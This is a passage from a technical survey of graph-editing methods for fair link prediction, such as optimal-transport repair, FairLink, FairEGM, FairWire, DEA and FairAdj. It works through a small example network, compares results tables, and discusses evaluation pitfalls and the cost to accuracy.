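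DEA deletes only about 10% of the edges. In the standard version of Cora, this would raise the share of cross-topic edges from 19% to only 21% even if every deleted edge joined two papers on the same topic. FairDrop raises it to 41% in a typical copy. The change in the overall mix of edges therefore cannot explain much of DEA's effect, which must come from the particular edges it removes and from the GNN's adjusted weights. The penalty-only version supports the second explanation because it changes no edges.

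### Matching the two groups' connections

DEA changes the graph and the model together, whereas Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, repair the adjacency matrix once, before training. They treat each person's row in the matrix as a point, so people of two nationalities form two clouds of points. The repair moves the clouds together until they coincide, so a model can no longer predict a person's nationality from their row.

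Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the clouds. The cost of matching two people is the squared distance between their rows, which for rows of zeros and ones is the number of places where they differ. The network of eight people has these costs:

| | Eva | Fay | Gus | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cal | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dan | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

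Ana and Eva are friends, but matching them has the highest cost because they have no friends in common. One of the lowest-cost solutions matches Ana with Fay, Ben with Eva, Cal with Gus and Dan with Hal, for a total of 14. The solution is a table γ, called the transport plan, whose entry for i and j is the share of the total weight that moves between them. When the groups differ in size, the plan divides some people among several matches.

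Each person's new row is an average of their own row and their match's. If A₀ and A₁ are the rows of the two groups, N₀ and N₁ the numbers of people and π₀ and π₁ the groups' shares of the network, then

Ã₀ = π₀A₀ + π₁N₀γA₁,

Ã₁ = π₁A₁ + π₀N₁γᵀA₀.

Laclau and colleagues print these formulas without N₀ and N₁. But each row of γ sums to only 1/N₀, so without these factors the other group's contribution would almost vanish in a large network. In the example, both shares are one half, and the two people in each match end up with the same row.

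| Matched pair | Connections after the repair |
|---|---|
| Ana and Fay | Eva 1, Ben ½, Dan ½, Gus ½ |
| Ben and Eva | Ana 1, Cal ½, Fay ½, Hal ½ |
| Cal and Gus | Ben ½, Dan ½, Fay ½, Hal ½ |
| Dan and Hal | Ana ½, Cal ½, Eva ½, Gus ½ |

The total weight stays the same, but the cross-group share rises from 11% to 50%. Even Cal, whom reweighting could not help, gains links to Fay and Hal. Eleven pairs who were not friends now have some weight between them, and all are cross-group.

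The choice of new links is partly arbitrary, because matching Cal with Hal and Dan with Gus would also total 14 but link Cal to Eva and Gus instead.

### Why matching rows leads to parity

Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) give an argument for the repair in *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport*. If the rows of the adjacency matrix have the same distribution in both groups, then a pair of rows has the same distribution whether the two people are drawn from one group or from different groups. Any predictor that scores a pair only from its two rows must then give both types of pair the same average score.

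Laclau and colleagues' theorem offers less support. It concerns disparate impact, the rate at which a system predicts cross-group links divided by the rate for same-group links, where 1 means parity. The theorem shows that if the groups are equal in size and the predictor favours same-group pairs, disparate impact is at most the ratio of the two groups' participation rates. But completely segregated groups can have equal participation rates, so this upper bound can be 1 while disparate impact is 0. The method works because it aligns whole rows, which is a much stronger condition than equalising participation.

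A repair can still treat similar people differently. Ben and Dan had identical connections before the repair, namely Ana and Cal. Afterwards, Ben also has links to Fay and Hal, while Dan has links to Eva and Gus. This violates individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. To prevent it, Laclau and colleagues add a penalty when they search for the transport plan:

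λ × Σ Kᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²,

where rᵢ is the row that the plan assigns to person i, and Kᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j were close neighbours before the repair and 0 otherwise. They count each person's three nearest neighbours. In the example, the plan could match Ben half with Eva and half with Hal, and do the same for Dan. The total cost would still be 14, and the two would keep identical rows.

In real networks, protecting these similarities conflicts with mixing the groups. Laclau and colleagues tested the repair on 1,490 US political blogs from 2005, with political leaning as the sensitive attribute. They computed vectors with node2vec and with conditional network embedding (CNE), the model that DeBayes modifies. Consistency measures individual fairness and is highest when similar nodes receive similar predictions.

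| Graph | node2vec: AUC | node2vec: disparate impact | node2vec: consistency | CNE: AUC | CNE: disparate impact | CNE: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 93% | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Repaired, λ = 0 | 66% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 86% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Repaired, λ = 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.91 | 91% | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The penalty recovers most of the lost accuracy by keeping most of the segregation. The assortativity coefficient, which is 1 when all links are same-group and about 0 under random mixing, was 0.81 in the original network. The plain repair lowered it to 0.14. With the penalty, it was 0.59 even at λ = 0.005, and 0.68 at λ = 1. When people's closest neighbours are nearly all in their own group, preserving their similarity to those neighbours also preserves the segregation.

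With more than two groups, the method moves every group onto a barycentre, a set of average rows as close as possible to all the groups at once, but this works less well. In artificial networks with two groups of equal size, the repair reduced the AUC of a classifier predicting a node's group from its vector to 48%, about chance, down from 92%. With three groups, the AUC fell only from 95% to 91%. On the DBLP co-authorship network, where the groups are five continents, disparate impact with node2vec rose from 0.14 to 1.26, so the predictor now favoured cross-continent pairs, and the AUC fell from 98% to 78%. Laclau and colleagues think the unequal group sizes are the most likely cause.

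### Repairing node features as well

Since node features can reveal a person's group too, DyadicOT, the method of Yang and colleagues, attaches each node's features to its row and matches the two together. The cost of matching nodes i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = η‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + (1 − η)‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²,

where x stands for the features, e for the adjacency row, and η sets their relative importance. The repair then averages both the features and the connections of matched nodes.

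On Cora, disparate impact improved from 0.27 to 0.84, but link prediction accuracy fell from 82.9% to 61.4%. On Citeseer, disparate impact improved from 0.37 to 0.65 and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.5%. Yang and colleagues describe the loss on Cora as tolerable. If half the test pairs were real edges, guessing would score 50%, and the loss would be about two thirds of the predictor's advantage over guessing.

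The experiments also don't test the method's main idea. Yang and colleagues computed all the vectors with node2vec, which uses only a network's edges, so the repaired features could not affect the predictor. The original features affected the results only by helping to decide which nodes to match. A GNN that takes features as input would be a better test.

### Learning a new graph

*Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (Liu, Chen and Imani, 2024) introduces FairLink, which goes further by discarding the original edges. FairLink starts with random links among the same number of nodes and learns a graph on which ordinary training produces fairer predictions.

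The new graph also has to teach a model the same things about links as the original. FairLink ensures this by gradient matching. At each training step, it calculates how the original graph would change the predictor's weights and how the new graph would change them, and then adjusts the new graph to make the two changes more alike. If they agreed at every step, a model would end up with the same weights whichever graph it trained on. The loss is

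D(g, g′) + α ΔDP,

plus a term that discourages large weights. Here g and g′ are the gradients on the original and the new graph, D is the distance between them, ΔDP is the parity gap and α sets the importance of fairness.

Earlier work on gradient matching compared only the directions of the gradients. The gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), for example, point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, although the first would change the weights ten times as much. FairLink adds the Euclidean distance between the gradients, here 4.5, to the cosine distance after multiplying it by a tunable factor.

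Learning every entry of the new adjacency matrix separately would take a lot of computation. The citation network PubMed has 19,717 papers, so its matrix has 389 million entries. FairLink instead learns 500 feature values for each paper, about 10 million in all, and a small neural network that calculates the edges from these features. It alternates between updating the features and updating the network.

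Liu and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, a common type of GNN, on the finished graphs and compared it with a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) trained on the original graphs.

| Network | VGAE: AUC | VGAE: parity gap | FairLink: AUC | FairLink: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 96.2% | 20.9 points | 95.2% | 5.4 points |
| DBLP | 90.8% | 7.4 points | 88.7% | 1.3 points |
| Google+ | 94.9% | 6.4 points | 94.4% | 1.4 points |
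| Facebook | 94.7% | 2.0 points | 93.7% | 0.8 points |

The parity gap fell by between 59% and 82%, while AUC fell by at most about two points. Part of this difference could come from the change of model, because the comparison includes no GraphSAGE trained on the original graphs. The VGAE's gap on PubMed also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

The two parts of the loss conflict. If the gradients matched perfectly, training on the new graph would give a model the same weights as training on the original, including whatever in them favours same-group pairs. Any gain in fairness would then have to come from computing the node vectors on the new graph. In practice the match is imperfect, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the new graph from the effect of the changed weights.

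Liu and colleagues also trained three other types of GNN on graphs that FairLink had learned with GraphSAGE, and the gain in fairness partly carried over. In most combinations of model and network, the predictions were fairer than those of the uncorrected VGAE and node2vec, but GraphSAGE remained the fairest on all four networks.

### Simulated edits and structural penalties

*FairEGM* (Current, He and colleagues, 2022) simulates three kinds of edit inside the first layer of a GNN, which gives the effect of new nodes and edges without storing them.

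- Global fairness optimisation (GFO) gives every node an invisible partner, connected only to that node. The partner's features are free to take any value, so this amounts to adding a learned correction to each node's neighbourhood average.
- Constrained fairness optimisation (CFO) adds a few artificial nodes, such as 10 or 100, and connects each of them to everyone with learned weights.
- Fair edge weighting (FEW) learns new weights for existing edges, which may be negative or differ between the two directions.

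On Cora, GFO learns 3.9 million numbers and CFO with ten nodes learns about 41,000. In both methods, the prediction error updates only the ordinary GNN weights, and a fairness loss updates only the simulated edit. The fairness loss compares the mix of groups among each node's possible partners, weighted by their scores, with the mix in the whole network.

Current and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the mix of groups among each node's k nearest nodes differed from the mix in the whole network. For the 40 nearest nodes on Cora, the divergence fell from 0.91 to 0.13 with GFO and to 0.24 with ten artificial nodes, but only to 0.72 with FEW. The AUC stayed at about 73% throughout. FEW was generally the weakest of the three on the other networks too, because it can only rearrange information from a node's existing neighbours, whereas artificial nodes can add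 new information.

For the ten nearest nodes on Cora, GFO improved the divergence only from 3.79 to 3.47, because the fairness loss averages scores over all possible partners. The uncorrected model already scored just 0.0001 on this loss, even though its top ten were far from balanced. A site that shows people ten suggestions would therefore see little benefit.

*FairWire* uses its theory to derive a penalty on the predicted edges instead of changing the input. For each group, it adds up the predicted scores of same-group pairs and divides by the size of the group. It then adds up the scores of the group's cross-group pairs, divides by the number of people outside the group, and penalises the difference between the two results. If a model predicted exactly the existing friendships in the network of eight people, each group would have a same-group total of 8 (counting each friendship from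 both ends) and a cross-group total of 1, giving a penalty of 8/4 − 1/4 = 1.75 per group. The penalty can be calculated on small batches of nodes, so training doesn't need every pair in memory at once.

In link prediction tests, the penalty cut the parity gap on Cora from 27.0 to 4.8 points, and the AUC fell from 94.4% to 92.2%. On Citeseer, the gap fell from 27.4 to 8.6 points with almost no loss of AUC. The penalty was less effective on a network of Amazon photography products, where a light penalty reduced the gap from 32.7 to 27.8 points. A heavier one reduced it to 24.6 but lowered the AUC by about two points.

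*FairWire* also applies the penalty to a model that generates artificial graphs, which an organisation could share without revealing anyone's real connections or group. A link predictor trained on the real Cora network had a parity gap of 27.7 points. Training on artificial versions of Cora raised the gap to 35.7 points without the penalty and lowered it to 12.9 with it. The AUC was about 87% for the artificial versions, with or without the penalty, well below the 95% from training on the real network.

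Outside fairness research, engineers often rewire graphs to make GNNs more accurate. Repeated averaging can make all the vectors too similar, and too much information from distant nodes may have to pass through a few edges. Adding or removing the right edges reduces both problems. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* (Wang, Fesser and Weber, 2026) shows that these techniques strengthen the bias already present in a graph's structure. Fair rewiring, however, often lowers accuracy, so the paper adds a fairness constraint to the accuracy-driven techniques. It also introduces a measure of topological bias, which separates bias in the connections from bias in the features. The paper reports a good balance between fairness and accuracy for graph learning tasks in general but doesn't single out link prediction, so its result is only indirect evidence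 here.

### Changing the graph once or during training

The remaining methods all have results for link prediction, but they differ in when they act and whether they add edges.

| Method | When it acts | Added edges | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-transport repair | Before training | Yes, with fractional weights | 3 |
| DyadicOT | Before training | Yes, with fractional weights | 2 |
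| FairLink | Before training | All edges are new | 4 |
| FairEGM | During training | Simulated, except in FEW | 4 |
| *FairWire* penalty | During training | None | 4 |
| DEA | During fine-tuning | None | 5 |

The main advantage of repairing the graph before training is that several teams can train different models on the same repaired graph without needing the group labels. But fairness still depends on the model. On the political blogs data, the same repair method gave a disparate impact of 0.54 with node2vec and 0.83 with CNE, so each new model needs its own fairness test.

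A repaired graph also goes out of date. When people make new friends, their rows change, and the best match for everyone else may change too. Redoing the matching for a network the size of Pokec-n, with 66,569 users, would require computing about 1.1 billion distances each time if the users were split into two equal groups. FairLink has to simulate training a model many times before real training starts, so it is worthwhile only if enough models use the graph. DEA's Sampler can score new edges as they appear, but its fine-tuning took 100 epochs, as many as the original training on four of the five networks.

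Methods that act during training give a designer more direct control over the balance between fairness and accuracy. In DEA and *FairWire*, raising λ puts more weight on the fairness penalty, and the effect shows up in the validation results of the same run. With optimal transport, every adjustment requires repairing the graph and training again. The λ in Laclau and colleagues' method also controls fairness only indirectly, because it preserves similarities between people and changes the mixing of groups as a side effect. Moving each row only part of the way towards its match would be more direct.

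Whether added edges are acceptable depends partly on whether they are informative. As a control, Laclau and colleagues added random cross-group edges to their three networks, and the AUC of node2vec fell to between 49% and 54%, no better than guessing. With edges chosen by optimal transport, it stayed between 66% and 96%. Poorly chosen edges can therefore make a predictor useless, which supports Li and colleagues' decision not to allow new edges in FairAdj.

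Added edges also make a graph unreliable as a record of who knows whom. Many sites explain a suggestion by naming mutual friends. In the repaired example, Cal has a link to Fay, so a site using that graph could wrongly tell Cal that Fay is a mutual friend. An operator would have to train on the repaired graph and use the original for everything users see. FairEGM avoids this risk because its extra nodes exist only inside the model.

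Most of the change falls on the smaller group, as it does with a single correction at the end of *FairProp*'s averaging. The repair formula keeps each person's own connections in proportion to their group's share of the network, so a member of a 5% minority keeps only 5% of their connections. The model then learns almost nothing about who the minority's members know.

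## How much accuracy the methods cost

On the citation network Cora, FairAdj at its strongest setting lowered AUC by nine points, while DEA made predictions fairer and slightly more accurate. Part of that difference comes from the methods and part from how researchers tested them.

### What a sound test needs

Researchers measure accuracy on hidden edges, which must also be missing from the adjacency matrix that the model averages over. Suppose we hide the friendship between Ana and Ben in the network of eight people, where each person starts with a vector that only identifies them. After one round of averaging, the pair scores 0.17 if the friendship stays in the matrix and 0 if we remove it. The 0.17 comes from the very edge the model is supposed to predict. Leaving test edges in the matrix also distorts comparisons between methods. A method that deletes same-group edges deletes some of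 these test edges too, so it seems to lose accuracy that the plain model would never have in real use. For the same reason, researchers should hide the test edges before they repair a graph.

The choice of non-edges also affects how much accuracy a method appears to lose. On Cora, the predictor that uses only whether two papers share a topic reaches an AUC of about 82% with random non-edges, but it would reach exactly 50% if the non-edges had the same mix of pair types as the edges. Removing topic information therefore appears to reduce accuracy more when the non-edges are random. Oldenburg and colleagues matched the mix and drew separate non-edges for training, validation and testing. They had to design this scheme themselves because Mattos and colleagues had not described theirs.

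Unlike AUC, some parity gaps depend on a threshold. Spinelli and colleagues compare selection rates, which are the shares of same-group and cross-group pairs that score above a threshold. In the network of eight people, the unconnected pairs score between 0.50 and 0.56 after the sigmoid, and small changes in the threshold produce very different gaps.

| Threshold | Same-group pairs selected | Cross-group pairs selected | Gap |
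|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 15 | 73 points |
| 0.53 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 15 | 100 points |
| 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 15 | 50 points |
| 0.56 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 15 | 0 points |

The gap in average scores is 4 points throughout. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold on validation data before seeing the test results. Spinelli and colleagues searched for the best threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for each method but do not describe a validation set.

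Results also depend on which edges the researchers hide, so a test needs several random splits. The variation can be large. *FAROS* (2025) generates artificial graphs after switching some nodes' attributes. Link predictors trained on its versions of Cora had average parity gaps of 10.4 points with one generator and 10.0 with another, but the standard deviations, 5.3 and 7.6 points, were too large to tell which generator is fairer.

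The plain model and the corrected one should also be trained for the same number of epochs. In their main results on Citeseer, Spinelli and colleagues report an AUC of 86.7% for a plain GNN and 88.2% for DEA. When they gave the plain GNN the extra epochs that DEA uses for fine-tuning, its AUC was 88.6%, so DEA's gain becomes a small loss when training is equal. Methods that delete edges should also be compared with deleting the same number of edges at random.

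Researchers should report how they decided when to stop training. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compared stopping rules for models that classify people in a credit network. FairDrop's equal-opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates between groups, fell from 0.70 to 0.21 when the stopping rule took fairness into account.

### Results on three citation networks

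The most complete early comparison comes from the papers that introduced FairDrop and DEA. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the parity gap in percentage points. T₂ is the number of fairness steps in each round of FairAdj, and the DEA row uses the CovM penalty.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 88.0% / 53.5 | 86.7% / 42.6 | 94.5% / 43.9 |
| Random dropping | 90.1% / 56.4 | 88.0% / 44.9 | 94.6% / 43.7 |
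| FairDrop | 90.1% / 52.9 | 88.4% / 42.6 | 94.8% / 42.5 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 5 | 83.0% / 40.7 | 86.7% / 39.2 | 84.1% / 32.3 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 20 | 79.0% / 32.3 | 82.5% / 31.0 | 82.1% / 28.9 |
| DEA | 89.4% / 35.0 | 88.2% / 25.3 | 95.6% / 45.0 |

All the figures are averages over ten random splits. The 2023 paper on DEA repeats the 2021 figures for the other methods exactly, so it adds a new method to the earlier experiments but does not confirm them independently.

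FairDrop's parity gap on Cora is 0.6 points smaller than the plain model's, well within one standard deviation (2.4 points). Its AUC is clearly higher, but random dropping produced the same gain. FairDrop's parity gap is smaller than random dropping's by 3.5 points on Cora, 2.3 on Citeseer and 1.2 on PubMed, with no loss of AUC. If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of the difference on Cora would be about 1.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In this comparison, FairDrop is a slightly fairer form of dropout that has little effect on the plain model's parity gap.

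FairAdj with T₂ = 20 narrowed the gap by 21 points on Cora and lowered AUC by nine. On Citeseer, it narrowed the gap by 12 points and lowered AUC by four. AUC fell most on PubMed, by 12 points, while the gap narrowed by 15. The milder setting, T₂ = 5, avoided the AUC loss on Citeseer and still narrowed the gap there by 3.4 points, but it lowered AUC on PubMed by ten points.

DEA achieved most of FairAdj's reduction on Cora and a larger reduction than FairAdj on Citeseer, with a higher AUC than the plain model on both. It achieved no reduction on PubMed.

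One likely reason is that DEA's penalty, which covers only real edges, had less to correct on PubMed. The plain GNN already treated real same-topic and cross-topic edges fairly similarly there. Its equalised-odds gap, which is at least as large as the difference in true positive rates, was 13.2 points, compared with 34.8 on Cora.

Most of PubMed's parity gap comes from the network itself. About 75% of its edges join papers on the same topic, compared with 36% of unconnected pairs. If a test set contains one random non-edge for every edge, a perfect predictor predicts links for 68% of the same-topic pairs and 28% of the cross-topic pairs, a gap of 40 points. The plain GNN's gap is only slightly larger, at 43.9 points. Any method that brings the gap far below 40 points must make predictions that this test counts as errors.

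But parity alone does not explain FairAdj's loss of accuracy. In a test set of 2,000 such pairs, about 890 would be cross-topic. Selecting another 133 of them would lower the plain model's gap from 43.9 to 28.9 points, the same as FairAdj's. Even if all 133 were wrong, the share of correct predictions would fall from 88.0% to about 81%, compared with 73.8% for FairAdj. At least half of the loss must therefore come from something other than the smaller gap, such as how FairAdj changes the weights or the variational autoencoder it uses instead of the plain GNN.

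The type of GNN also matters for the other methods. Spinelli and colleagues repeated the tests with a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora, FairDrop narrowed the GAT's gap from 54.9 to 48.9 points and lowered its AUC by half a point, a much better result than with the plain GNN. DEA's advantage almost disappeared, with a gap of 48.1 points. Neither result necessarily holds for other models.

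### Why accuracy can rise when edges disappear

Random dropping raised the plain GNN's AUC by 2.1 points on Cora and 1.3 on Citeseer, even though it hid half the network's edges in every epoch. Spinelli and colleagues point out that dropping edges is known to limit overfitting, because the model cannot rely on the details of any one copy of the network, and over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the node vectors too similar.

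Edge dropping may have a further benefit in link prediction. During ordinary training, the edges that the model learns to predict are also in the matrix it averages over, so each edge affects the vectors of the two nodes it joins. Hidden test edges have no such effect because they aren't in the matrix. For example, Ana and Ben's score is 0.17 with their friendship in the matrix and 0 without it. A model trained on the full network can learn to depend on this effect, which is useless for finding new friends. Dropping half the edges in each epoch removes the effect half the time and makes training more like the test.

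Deleting some edges may also improve accuracy by itself. Spinelli and colleagues trained DEA's Sampler, the small network that chooses which edges to delete, with accuracy as its only goal. The AUC rose from 88.0% to 89.8% on Cora, from 86.7% to 88.6% on Citeseer and from 94.5% to 95.0% on PubMed. With the fairness penalty, DEA's AUC was 0.4 points lower than this on Cora and Citeseer, and 0.6 points higher on PubMed. The small loss on Cora and Citeseer doesn't show in DEA's overall result because the Sampler's gain is larger.

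Dropping edges does not always improve accuracy. On PubMed, random dropping lowered the GAT's AUC from 93.2% to 88.4%, and FairDrop lowered it to 89.2%. Dropping edges also made the plain GNN less accurate on the DBLP and Facebook networks. When AUC rises under FairDrop, both dropout and the favouring of cross-group edges may contribute, and only a comparison with random dropping can separate their effects.

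### A friendship network

A correction should reduce accuracy less on the university network UNC28, where gender is a weak predictor of friendship, than on the citation networks. Li and colleagues' results agree with this. Their table also allows a cleaner comparison, because FairAdj and the plain variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) share the same base model. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | AUC | Parity gap | Gap on real edges | Largest gap in false negative rates |
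|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VGAE | 87.6% | 2.24 | 1.50 | 7.62 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 5 | 87.0% | 1.53 | 0.32 | 2.84 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 20 | 87.0% | 1.57 | 0.34 | 2.76 |
| node2vec | 87.2% | 2.75 | 1.30 | 12.56 |
| Fairwalk | 87.2% | 2.79 | 1.17 | 12.71 |

With T₂ = 20, FairAdj cut the parity gap by 30%, and AUC fell by 0.6 points, about one standard deviation. On the three citation networks, it cut the gap by a similar proportion, between 27% and 40%, but AUC fell by 4 to 12 points. The parity gap on UNC28 was already small, so the more useful improvement is in the false negative rates. FairAdj reduced the largest difference in these rates between the two types of friendship from 7.6 points to 2.8. Fairwalk's results were almost the same as those of node2vec, the method it modifies.

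The suggestions users see can change a lot even when AUC falls by only 0.6 points. Suppose a test set has 1,000 edges and 1,000 non-edges, which makes a million comparisons. If ten non-edges move from the middle of the ranking to the very top, each now ranks above about 500 more edges. The AUC falls by only about half a point, but the top ten suggestions are all wrong.

Li and colleagues therefore also examined the top of the ranking on UNC28 and Citeseer. They took the highest-scoring pairs, up to a given percentage of the test set, and measured diversity (the number of cross-group pairs divided by the number of same-group pairs) and recall (the share of real test edges that appeared among these top pairs). On both networks, FairAdj's top pairs were more diverse but included fewer of the real edges.

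UNC28 itself has 29,075 cross-gender friendships and 36,212 same-gender ones, a ratio of 0.80 on this measure of diversity. A list of only randomly chosen real friendships would have about the same ratio, so a designer who wants a higher one has to accept some suggestions that the test counts as wrong.

### What newer comparisons change

These results are early and come from small networks. The most recent broad comparison, in *FairProp*, uses the same three citation networks but obtains very different figures for some methods. Two of the methods in the table edit the graph before training. EDITS changes both edges and node features, while FairEdit adds and deletes edges. APPNP is the uncorrected model that *FairProp* builds on. Each cell again gives the AUC and the parity gap in points.

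| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 90.8% / 3.1 | 88.5% / 1.4 | 95.7% / 8.1 |
| FairDrop | 92.2% / 2.2 | 90.0% / 1.5 | 96.7% / 6.0 |
| FairAdj | 91.5% / 1.9 | 88.8% / 1.3 | 96.9% / 5.0 |
| EDITS | 90.5% / 0.9 | 87.9% / 0.8 | 96.6% / 2.8 |
| FairEdit | 79.9% / 1.5 | 80.8% / 1.2 | 91.4% / 0.4 |
| *FairWire* penalty | 81.1% / 0.0 | 81.7% / 0.0 | 91.7% / 0.1 |

The gaps are much smaller than in the earlier table because *FairProp* compares average scores, not selection rates, and divides the papers into two groups by whether their topic number is odd or even. Many pairs of papers on different topics therefore count as same-group.

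On PubMed, FairAdj reached an AUC of 96.9%, compared with 82.1% and 84.1% in the earlier experiments. The way papers were grouped for evaluation can't explain this difference, because AUC doesn't depend on it. The coarser grouping could have made training easier, though, since FairAdj tries to equalise scores between whichever groups the designer chooses. Different step sizes or a different number of fairness steps could also be responsible. FairAdj's accuracy varied between studies on other networks too. When Oldenburg and colleagues reran it, precision on two of them was more than 40 points higher than Mattos and colleagues had reported. The nine-point loss on Cora is therefore the result of one set-up, and reweighting edges won't always reduce accuracy by the same amount.

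The new comparison also doesn't show how much accuracy the methods lose, because its table doesn't include the uncorrected versions of the models they use. FairDrop and FairAdj both have a higher AUC than APPNP, but some of that advantage could come from those models.

Among the methods that edit the graph, EDITS has the best balance between fairness and accuracy. On Cora, its fairness gap is less than a third of APPNP's, and its AUC is only 0.3 points lower. Because EDITS changes features as well as edges, this result does not show that editing edges alone would be enough.

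Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness, and one row in a table shows results for only one value. In *FairWire*'s own tests, its penalty gave an AUC of 92.2% on Cora with a parity gap of 4.8 points, whereas here the AUC is 81.1% and the gap is zero. The two studies measured the gap differently, but the much lower AUC suggests that the penalty was also stronger here relative to the rest of the loss. A better comparison would run each method at several settings and compare the gaps at equal AUC. *FairProp* comes close to this by also comparing only the methods that kept at least 98% of APPNP's AUC. Among those, *FairProp* had the smallest gap on every network.

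All of these comparisons of AUC and parity gap use networks with 20,000 nodes or fewer. Mattos and colleagues tested larger social networks but measured precision among the top 1,000 pairs instead of AUC.

### Training time

The methods also differ in training time. On Cora, Spinelli and colleagues took 2 seconds to train a GNN with FairDrop, 16 seconds with FairAdj at T₂ = 5 and 41 seconds at T₂ = 20. A difference of 39 seconds is too small to affect the choice of method, but it grows with the size of the network.

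FairDrop makes one random decision per edge, while every fairness step in FairAdj computes a score for every pair of nodes. Their version of Cora has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. The version of Pokec-n in *FairProp* has 66,569 users and 517,047 friendships, about 65 times as many edges but 560 times as many pairs. If training time grew in proportion to edges for FairDrop and to pairs for FairAdj, FairDrop would take about two minutes on Pokec-n, and FairAdj at T₂ = 20 would take more than six hours. Memory is a tighter limit. A full table of scores for Pokec-n has 4.4 billion entries and takes up almost 18 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, in addition to whatever else training needs to store.

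Tuning multiplies these times. Testing five settings on ten random splits requires 50 training runs, which on Cora take less than two minutes in total with FairDrop and about 34 minutes with FairAdj at T₂ = 20. The longer training time could rule out FairAdj, however accurate it is, for a site that retrains its model every day on a large network.

### Whether accuracy is the right yardstick

All the accuracy losses so far are based on how well a predictor recovers a network's hidden edges. Subramonian objects to judging predictors this way because test labels often record past discrimination, as when a hiring system learns from earlier hiring decisions. High test accuracy then partly reflects how well the model repeats that discrimination. Subramonian therefore wants researchers to stop using the phrase "fairness-utility tradeoff", which suggests that a fair model can't also perform well.

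The way AUC is calculated supports the objection for segregated networks. AUC compares real edges with non-edges, and when the non-edges are chosen at random, these comparisons divide as follows.

| Real edge and non-edge | Cora | UNC28 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-group edge, cross-group non-edge | 66% | 27% |
| Cross-group edge, same-group non-edge | 3% | 23% |
| Both same-group or both cross-group | 30% | 50% |

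A model that always favours same-group pairs gets every comparison in the first row right and every one in the second row wrong. On Cora, that means about 20 right for each one wrong. On UNC28, the numbers right and wrong are nearly equal. A fall in AUC on Cora may therefore mean only that the model has stopped favouring papers on the same topic, whereas a fall of the same size on UNC28 would be stronger evidence that it has become worse at identifying likely friends.

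In a citation network, readers may want a predictor that favours links between papers on the same topic. But if a social network had Cora's mix of within-group and cross-group edges because people had little chance to meet across groups, suggesting the connections they had missed would lower a predictor's AUC.

A designer needs to measure usefulness as well as parity, because a useless predictor can easily achieve parity. One that gives every pair the same score has a parity gap of zero and an AUC of 50%. It would suggest random strangers, which would help few people in any group. *FairProp* also acknowledges that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy when the sensitive attribute is correlated with what the model predicts, and adds that a small gap does not prove that a system is equitable.

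Subramonian's question, "Utility for whom?", suggests measuring accuracy for each group rather than giving up on accuracy. Fairness can make a system more useful to a minority even if its overall accuracy falls, and an average over all users would hide this. The false negative rates on UNC28 only partly answer the question. The gap in these rates between the two types of friendship shrank, which could mean that FairAdj found more of the friendships that the plain model had missed, or that it found fewer of the others.

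Researchers could learn more by calculating AUC separately for each type of pair, using only the comparisons in the table's last row. For cross-group pairs, this would measure how often two friends from different groups score higher than two people from different groups who are not friends, so favouring same-group pairs would not raise it. If this AUC stayed the same after a correction while the overall AUC fell, the model would have lost only its preference for one type of pair. If both fell, the correction would have damaged the model's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

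## When changing the edges fails, and how to tell

Changing the edges can fail in a way that looks like success if you check only the parity gap. On the DBLP co-authorship network, FairAdj had the smallest parity gap of all the methods Spinelli and colleagues compared, but it could hardly predict links any more. Other failures are obvious, such as when FairAdj runs out of memory on a large network.

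### The predictor stops working

The sensitive attribute in DBLP is the continent where an author works. The plain GNN had an AUC of 86.3% and a parity gap of 38.2 points. With FairAdj at T₂ = 20, the gap fell to 11.5 points, but the AUC fell to 57.5%, not far above chance. Nearly random scores are about the same for every type of pair, so the gap would have shrunk even if FairAdj had done nothing about continents.

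We can estimate by how much. Suppose we replace a share q of the plain GNN's decisions with coin tosses. The tosses do not depend on continents, so every gap in selection rates shrinks by the factor 1 − q. If half the test pairs are real edges, the amount by which accuracy (the share of correct decisions) exceeds 50% shrinks by the same factor. At a lower accuracy a, the plain GNN with coin tosses would therefore have a gap of

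plain gap × (a − 50%) / (plain accuracy − 50%).

| Method on DBLP | AUC | Accuracy | Parity gap | Coin-toss gap at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 86.3% | 82.4% | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Random dropping | 80.5% | 75.6% | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| FairDrop | 80.8% | 74.0% | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 20 | 57.5% | 58.5% | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| DEA with CovM | 86.1% | 81.4% | 23.7 | 37.0 |

Random dropping, FairDrop and FairAdj all left roughly the same gap as coin tosses would produce. Only DEA narrowed the gap by much more than its loss of accuracy explains.

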